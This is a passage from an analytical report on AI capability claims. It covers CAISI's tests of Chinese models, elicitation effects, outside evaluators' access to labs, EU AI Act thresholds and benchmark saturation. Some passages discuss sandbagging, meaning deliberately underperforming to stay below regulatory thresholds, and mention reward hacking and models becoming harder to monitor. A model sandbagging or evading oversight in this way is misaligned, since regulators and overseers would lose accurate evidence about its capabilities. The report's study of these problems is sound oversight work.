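CAISI had also changed its set of tests. The July report omits abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and adds ExploitBench, a hacking test for which V4 Pro has no score. GLM-5.2's better hacking and the new selection of tests may each account for some of the apparent progress. An eight-month lag in May and a six-month lag in July are therefore not good evidence that China was catching up by a month every month.

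The GLM-5.2 report also shows how scores can depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt.

With the developer's recommended prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on the three tests, close to the best American models. A 5% reduction would have put it last among the five models in CAISI's table on all three. A tester who had not looked up the developer's instructions could have published a low score in good faith, and readers would have taken it as evidence that Z.ai had exaggerated. CAISI deserves credit for using the prompt and reporting the difference it made.

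CAISI also tried to get the best from the American models. It ran Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, which customers could not do, so that the models would refuse fewer tasks. This is the right choice for measuring the models' capabilities, but it may overstate the American lead for a security company choosing a product, because the public versions can block some of the same work.

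### Why other estimates of the gap differ

Several other organisations published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap as a percentage, as does Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure.

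| Source of the estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best public American models |
| Epoch AI, May | 4 months | The best open-weight models and the best closed ones |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | The best Chinese and American models |
| AI Index 2026 | 2.7% | The top American and Chinese models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, May to October | 9%, then 6%, then about 3% | Chinese and American models' performance |

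Epoch AI's four-month figure covers open-weight models from any country during five months of 2026, while its seven-month figure covers Chinese models, open or closed, over several years. Epoch AI warns that the four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Leading American companies also do not always release their best models.

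The percentages can't be converted into months without more information, because a harder test gives a larger percentage. By CAISI's figures, V4 Pro scored 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond and 44% lower on PortBench, and its ability estimate of 800 was 37% lower than GPT-5.5's 1260. All three percentages compare the same two models in the same month.

Percentages are even less meaningful for ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary. The AI Index has used Arena's ratings for its comparison of the two countries. If the top model has a rating of 1500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so voters would prefer it to the best Chinese model about 56% of the time. Adding 1000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing the models or the votes. Arena's voters also mostly judge single answers to everyday requests, so the ratings would hardly reflect a difference in hacking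 or long programming tasks.

Estimates from autumn 2026 differ. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The newspaper also quotes Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as putting the gap at two to three months. He does not explain how he measured it, and China Daily is a state newspaper, so the national-interest objection to CAISI applies here too. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and other pressures.

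Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between subjects, as Kimi K3 illustrates. Moonshot announced this open-weight model in July 2026 with results on 35 tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat its American rivals Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly matched the developer's table, whereas the outside ranking of V4 Pro had not matched its developer's. A company that wanted a general assistant could reasonably conclude that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier, while the British and American institutes, which tested it on hacking, could reasonably conclude that it was far behind.

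### Access, funding and the right to publish

CAISI needed no permission to test V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. But the developer of a closed model controls the service outsiders use to reach it, and only the developer can switch off its safeguards for a test. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model or a company's own records only on terms the company accepts.

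Two companies offered such terms in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

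METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions.

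METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. Earlier in the year, METR had run a smaller exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR had deeper access in October, but its report was less open, perhaps because the evaluators had seen more sensitive information.

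OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Outsiders can rarely check a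 developer's own tests in this way.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

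Both sets of agreements mainly concern safety and risk, and neither requires a company to have its launch table checked. They could still matter for capability claims about unreleased models, because outsiders have no other way to test those models.

Money can also influence evaluators. Anthropic's stated criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially. Epoch AI's earlier contract with OpenAI over FrontierMath is an example of why this matters even when nobody has tampered with a score. Publicly funded testers such as CAISI do not depend on the companies for money, but they do depend on a government.

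Formal rules about money may miss other ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

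The last objection is the most serious. A bank examiner has legal powers, whereas an evaluator invited by a company may hesitate to publish something that would end the invitation. METR's openness about the October redactions is some evidence that it doesn't hesitate much, but readers cannot see criticisms that an evaluator withholds.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. CAISI's work on V4 Pro is strong on repeatability because anyone with enough computing power, including DeepSeek's own staff, can download the model, run it on the public tests and compare the results with CAISI's table.

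## Where laws and safety policies rely on capability claims

Some laws and company policies require extra duties or safeguards only for the most capable AI models, those that reach a set level of ability called a capability threshold. A regulator or company has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and most of the evidence comes from the model's developer. The developer wants a high score when it launches a model, but a low score may spare it expense and delay if the model is near a threshold.

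### How EU law defines a leading model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", where a provider is the company that puts a model on the market under its own name. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

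A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* reproduces, defines these as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The classification therefore depends on how a model compares with the state of the art. The European Commission reads it the same way, linking systemic risk to the most advanced, "i.e. state-of-the-art", models at any given time.

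The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or which tests decide this. It also depends on how models compare with one another, so a model could leave the class because its rivals improved, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first applies if the model has high-impact capabilities according to suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act does not name the benchmarks, but it presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

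A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes out just above the line:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25

On the second route, the Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model could therefore be designated without leading on any benchmark.

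### Contesting the presumption

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. A provider may learn this before training starts, since it plans its computing budget in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes that providers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for the main training run.

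A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines let the provider base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission designated the model under the second route, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

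A provider that contests the presumption may have to argue that its model falls well short of the best, perhaps weeks before claiming a lead on its launch page. The Commission could then cite the results table on that page against the provider. The procedure is more useful to a company that used a lot of compute on a mediocre model and can show that the model is mediocre.

### A formula for high-impact capabilities

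The JRC also published a method for measuring capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines four tests into one score: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The proposal represents its authors' opinion, not the Commission's, and they leave open whether it is suitable for legal classification.

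They ran 33 models on the four tests and filled in a few missing results statistically. They then rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. A technique called principal component analysis found the weighted sum of the four along which the models differed most. That one number captured 69% of the variation in the scores. Write the four test scores as fractions, with K for MMLU-Pro, S for GPQA Diamond, M for MATH level 5 and P for HumanEval. The formula is then:

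score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

A model with perfect marks would score 4.90. The weights look unequal mainly because scores are more spread out on some tests than on others. After rescaling, each test contributes between 23% and 26%. The paper also offers a simple average as an alternative that loses little.

The threshold is the score of a reference model, which the regulator would choose. For illustration they took OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%:

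2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

(The report gives 0.99, using unrounded weights.) Eight other models in the sample scored higher and would also have counted as having high-impact capabilities. If the reference had been OpenAI's o1-preview, with a score of 2.79, only that model and o3-mini would have qualified. The choice of reference model therefore matters more than the statistics, and the report rightly leaves it to the authority as a matter of law, policy and risk. According to the report, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice than GPT-4o by July 2025.

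To save money, a provider would run the tests in stages. A model that scored less than 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. Of the rest, only models that passed cut-offs of 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH would go on to the more expensive tests. The savings also matter legally, because EU law requires the regulator to keep its demands proportionate to their purpose, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out.

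Hobbhahn and colleagues also specify the test conditions. The model is given no worked examples, reasons step by step and answers at a set temperature, and the provider averages three runs on every test except MMLU-Pro. These rules would remove many of the differences in method that make launch tables hard to compare. They also propose that the authority revise the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months.

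The paper describes the method as robust enough for practical purposes. Leaving out one test at a time changed the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. But a regulator needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold, and a stable ranking does not settle that for models close to it. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

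A faulty run can distort an assessment much more. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the assessment at the first stage. The paper discloses this failure and stresses that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

They also considered sandbagging, in which a provider aims for a low score. The provider could train a model to fail the tests or deliberately run it badly. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator got a much better result with the same method, its figure would replace the provider's. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage sandbagging, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor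 model. That deterrent is weak if the provider reports the low score privately and publishes a better one from a different set-up, though the regulator could compare the two.

The proposed tests have quickly become outdated. The proposal already noted in 2025 that HumanEval might no longer separate the best models. It also suggested adding a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026 over leaked answers and faulty checks. All four tests in the worked example measure general ability, which may be a poor guide to a specific danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), therefore proposes using general tests as a first trigger and adding safety tests on subjects such as hacking and biological weapons.

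### The threshold and its enforcement in 2026

The compute threshold dates from 2023. The news service MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art".

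The Commission has moved slowly. An internal note from February 2026 made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still sets the threshold at 10^25. A class that the Act defines by the most advanced models therefore increasingly includes models far behind the frontier.

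Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for inaccurate answers to its requests. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

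Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The office may also lack the staff to do much more. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office can commission outside evaluations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and doing so would ease the shortage.

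Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, from July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art evaluation methods and thorough elicitation of models' capabilities. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*.

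The Code is not a technical standard, so following it does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. The objection is fair, since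 a provider supplies both the figure that makes its model subject to those duties and any arguments for exempting it.

### Thresholds in company policies

Leading developers have also written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Each developer sets its thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, although it may consult outsiders.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The levels are defined by real-world effects rather than benchmark scores. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career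 engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This baseline is fixed, unlike the EU's, which changes as the most advanced models improve.

Similarly, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. It uses early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels.

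Such levels are closer to the actual danger than a GPQA Diamond score, but someone has to judge whether the test results show that a model can do the work of a capable engineer or poses a serious hacking threat. An outsider who has only the scores cannot repeat that judgement.

Some policies change a company's duties according to what its rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar exception that applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

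Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made the comparison with rivals even more important. Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to hold back models unilaterally until the required safeguards were ready. It now promises to delay development if it considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, so claiming the state of the art could slow its own work.

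The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restraint protects few people and may let a less careful developer take the lead. But a company has to judge a rival's model from outside, often from the results table the rival published at launch, and it benefits from concluding that the rival has caught up.

### What American laws take from developers

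California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

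The state requires each large developer to describe its own capability threshold, rather than setting one for all of them, and to follow its published framework. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. A claim about coding or mathematics performance in a launch table would usually fall outside that ban, even if the same tests informed the company's view of the risk.

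New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the legislature, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Both states rely mainly on information from the developers themselves.

The federal testing centre, CAISI, makes its own measurements, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI is not a regulator, so a high score in one of its reports does not by itself create a duty for the developer.

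### Compute or measured capability as the trigger

Compute is a practical measure because developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, whereas they can test a model only once it exists. Unlike a test score, the compute figure doesn't depend on a prompt, a harness or a set of questions that may have leaked. An outsider can also check it roughly against the number of chips and the length of the run.

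People disagree about which training compute to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the JRC study, recommends counting only the large initial training run, partly to avoid remeasuring after every later adjustment. The AI Act's Recital 111 also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, objects that a developer cannot isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic data that ended up in the final training set. It adds that there is no standard way to measure training compute.

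A bigger weakness is that compute only approximates capability, as the recital acknowledges. Two models from the JRC sample show how far compute and capability can diverge. The compute figures below apply the rule of thumb to the developers' published numbers: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama, and 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | JRC score | Above GPT-4o's 0.99? |
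|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |

The compute rule covers the weaker model but not the stronger one, which was trained with less than a tenth as much compute. The JRC scores come from a trial with known faults, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the gap between the two models is wide. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o3 preview gained almost 12 points on ARC-AGI from extra samples, without further training.

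CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises relying on a single number as a departure from the Act's original approach, which regulated AI systems by their use, whatever the technology behind them. The industry submission also considers capability tests the best measure in principle, but concedes that benchmarks saturate and get replaced too quickly to give companies legal certainty yet. It therefore accepts compute for now and asks for capability tests as an optional alternative.

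Making the capability tests optional would be a mistake. A provider would choose them only when they exempted its model, so they could remove models such as Llama 3.1 405B from the class but would never add one like DeepSeek-V3. The tests need to be able to add models as well as remove them, so the regulator must be able to run them on models below the compute threshold.

The stronger design uses compute to flag models early and capability tests to decide what happens next. This requires a low compute threshold, because a wrongly flagged model means some paperwork and a round of tests for its provider, while a missed model escapes scrutiny unless the Commission notices it. The higher threshold of 10^26 proposed in the industry submission would spare more mediocre models, but the Commission would have to find more of the capable models trained with less compute by itself.

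## How faulty claims distort threshold decisions

Developers gain from high scores at a launch and from low ones near a threshold, so a faulty claim can mislead a regulator in either direction. A score that is too low exempts a dangerous model from the duties meant for it, while one that is too high places those duties on a harmless model and wastes the developer's money and the regulator's attention.

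Developers don't always have an incentive to score low, because calling a model dangerous also advertises its power to customers and investors. Some critics suspected this motive behind Anthropic's warnings about its hacking models in 2026.

### An honest score on the wrong side of the line

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a hazard test of 300 questions. A developer runs its model with default settings and gets 162 correct answers, or 54%. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/300), or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 48.4% to 59.6%. The whole interval is below 60%, so the developer reports that the law does not require the extra safeguards for its model.

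A second team gives the same model better tools, a better prompt and more time to reason. It gets 198 correct answers, or 66%, with an interval from 60.6% to 71.4%, which is now entirely above the threshold.

Both calculations are correct. The error bars show how much a score would vary with a different draw of questions in the same set-up, not how much a better set-up would change it. A longer test would only make the first result look more certain. With 3,000 questions, a score of 54% would have an interval from 52.2% to 55.8%.

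The higher score is the better guide to danger, because a malicious user can improve the set-up too. A 12-point difference is also modest. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller set of software repair tasks, depending on the harness. OpenAI concluded that it had to keep testing models after training, since outsiders might build better harnesses.

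A developer can arrive at the 54% without cheating. Engineers have a commercial reason to keep adjusting the set-up for a launch benchmark until the score stops rising, but on a hazard test it is natural to stop at the first reassuring score. A regulator could specify how much elicitation it expects, or set a lower score at which fuller testing becomes compulsory. If better elicitation typically added up to 12 points, a first-stage limit of 48% would have triggered fuller testing of this model.

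The error bars would not reveal the opposite mistake either. If the model had been exposed to the answers to 36 of the 198 questions and could not have solved them otherwise, 54% would be the fair score and 66% would be misleading.

### When the leader's score is inflated

Some thresholds, such as the EU's for systemic risk, depend on how capable the best model is. An inflated score for that model therefore changes its competitors' duties.

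Suppose a regulator classes any model within five points of the best reported test score as one of the most advanced, and gives its developer extra duties. The leading model can solve 80% of the test, but its developer reports 86% after training it on some of the questions. Two rivals accurately report 78% and 76%. The inflated score raises the cut-off from 75% to 81%, so neither rival has the extra duties that both should have. The leading developer's own duties stay the same, so it may not know that its claim affected anyone else's duties.

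The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU would have the same weakness if the regulator accepted a faulty score for the reference model. Ten extra points on GPQA Diamond would raise the threshold by 0.33, compared with GPT-4o's total of 0.98. A regulator could avoid this by running its own tests on the reference model.

Faulty claims can also affect company policies that refer to rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only if it considers itself the leader, so it could wrongly conclude from inflated results in a rival's launch table that the promise no longer applies. If OpenAI overestimated a rival's system that lacked comparable safeguards, it could use an exception in its own policy to relax its protections, even though no rival's system yet posed that danger.

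### Tests near their maximum score

A low score on an easy test can be good evidence of safety if the testers tried hard to raise it. A model that fails beginners' hacking exercises is unlikely to hack into a bank. But once models solve nearly every task, the test is saturated and can no longer provide this evidence. A score of 98% shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do.

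A saturated test also hides differences between models, because even a much stronger model can gain only a few points on easy tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that many of the tests first used to compare the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 were almost saturated. Newer, harder tests then revealed a large gap between the two models. Anyone who had argued from the first results that Mythos Preview added no new danger would have relied on tests that could not have detected such a danger.

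A test may be useful for only a short time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. By July, the most capable American models were averaging 28.5 steps, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI had warned in April that simulations without defenders would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

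The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. One hacking test in Epoch AI's collection has 898 tasks, but its makers estimate that only 60 to 70% are possible, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. If a safety policy set its danger level at 70% on this test, no model would reach it by solving the tasks as intended, and a score of 60% would look reassuring even though it was close to the maximum.

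### How little common benchmarks cover the named risks

A test can also measure the wrong thing even when models still score well below the maximum. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six well-known benchmarks cover the subjects that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to evaluate. These are 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine "propensities", or ways a model tends to behave, such as inventing facts.

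An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted 194,955 questions into these categories. Experts had labelled a sample of 597 by hand, and the model's labels mostly matched theirs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Subject in the Code of Practice | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (invent facts) | 104,640 |
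| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories by risk. They assigned 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human values, which leaves only 31 others. Even the 844 figure is generous, because most of the 813 come from philosophy exams, and a model that can explain Kant's ethics may still ignore its instructions.

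The paper acknowledges that an AI classifier makes mistakes, that six benchmarks do not cover the whole field and that it leaves out companies' private evaluations. But its choice of benchmarks matters more than it acknowledges. The researchers excluded programming tests because they saw little direct connection with safety, yet OpenAI had adopted one, SWE-bench Verified, to track autonomy. They also left out a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, according to the paper's own survey. Some of the zeros and near-zeros therefore result from the choice of benchmarks.

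Some of the labels are also implausible. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, although 41% of that exam is mathematics. These questions make up more than half of the 3,396 that the paper counts as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so the real coverage is probably lower than the stated 1.7%. The paper also includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the test has only 14,042, so most of them do not contribute to the MMLU scores that developers publish.

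These faults do not make the six benchmarks any better as safety evidence. A developer could report thousands of answers from them and still tell a regulator almost nothing about hacking or loss of control. The study is much weaker evidence for its claim that developers are "flying blind", because it did not look at the specialised tests they run. Epoch AI found about 15 hacking benchmarks with published scores by June 2026.

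### Whether faulty scores have misled officials

Most of the evidence shows only that a faulty score could mislead a regulator, and there is little public evidence that one has. In three prominent cases from 2024 to 2026, nobody has traced an official decision to a false score. OpenAI used a faulty test in its own risk policy, but there is no public evidence that it misclassified a model as a result. American lawmakers debating export controls had several conflicting estimates of China's progress, and some press reports exaggerated that progress. Governments that responded to Mythos Preview could check an important part of Anthropic's claims against independent tests.

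### SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's risk policy

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It was one of several tests the company used to judge whether a model had reached the Medium level of Model Autonomy, then a risk category in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI was mainly concerned at the time that the original SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they examined because the checks might reject correct repairs, and 38.3% because the descriptions were too vague. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the cleaned-up version. Some of the rise came from the new version having fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. A risk assessment based on the original test would have seriously understated what GPT-4o could do.

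OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the test's material in training, and that the test covered only a narrow part of the Medium level. It therefore knew about both kinds of error when it adopted the test, and both were still present when it abandoned the test in February 2026. By then, a score near 80% could overstate or understate a model's real ability, and a safety team could not correct for the error without knowing which.

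The damage was probably limited. OpenAI's announcement set no score at which a model would count as Medium, and the company planned to use other evaluations alongside the test. Its April 2025 framework stopped tracking Model Autonomy against set danger levels and kept long-range autonomy only as a research category. This case is good evidence that a company can build a risk measure on a test it later disowns, but it does not show that the measure led to an unsafe release.

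### China's distance from the frontier

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and the debate over those controls has partly been about how far ahead American models are. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time estimated a lead of three years or more.

Congress has since received much smaller estimates of the US lead over China. A report on DeepSeek by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the lead at about three months, not the often-quoted 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch AI's average of seven months to the same committee, and Kyle Chan told it the lag was "several months or more". The committee's members therefore did not depend on any single developer's launch table.

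The press was quicker to accept claims of parity. On 1 July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding software flaws. A week later, CAISI (2026) finished its own assessment, which put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Both findings could be correct, because finding a flaw is only one part of hacking and older models were already good at it. But a reader could easily have taken the headline to mean that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at hacking as a whole.

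Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the country's "commanding lead" was gone, relying largely on Arena's rankings. Chow wrote five days later that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". (His newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, which had just released one of the models he was writing about.)

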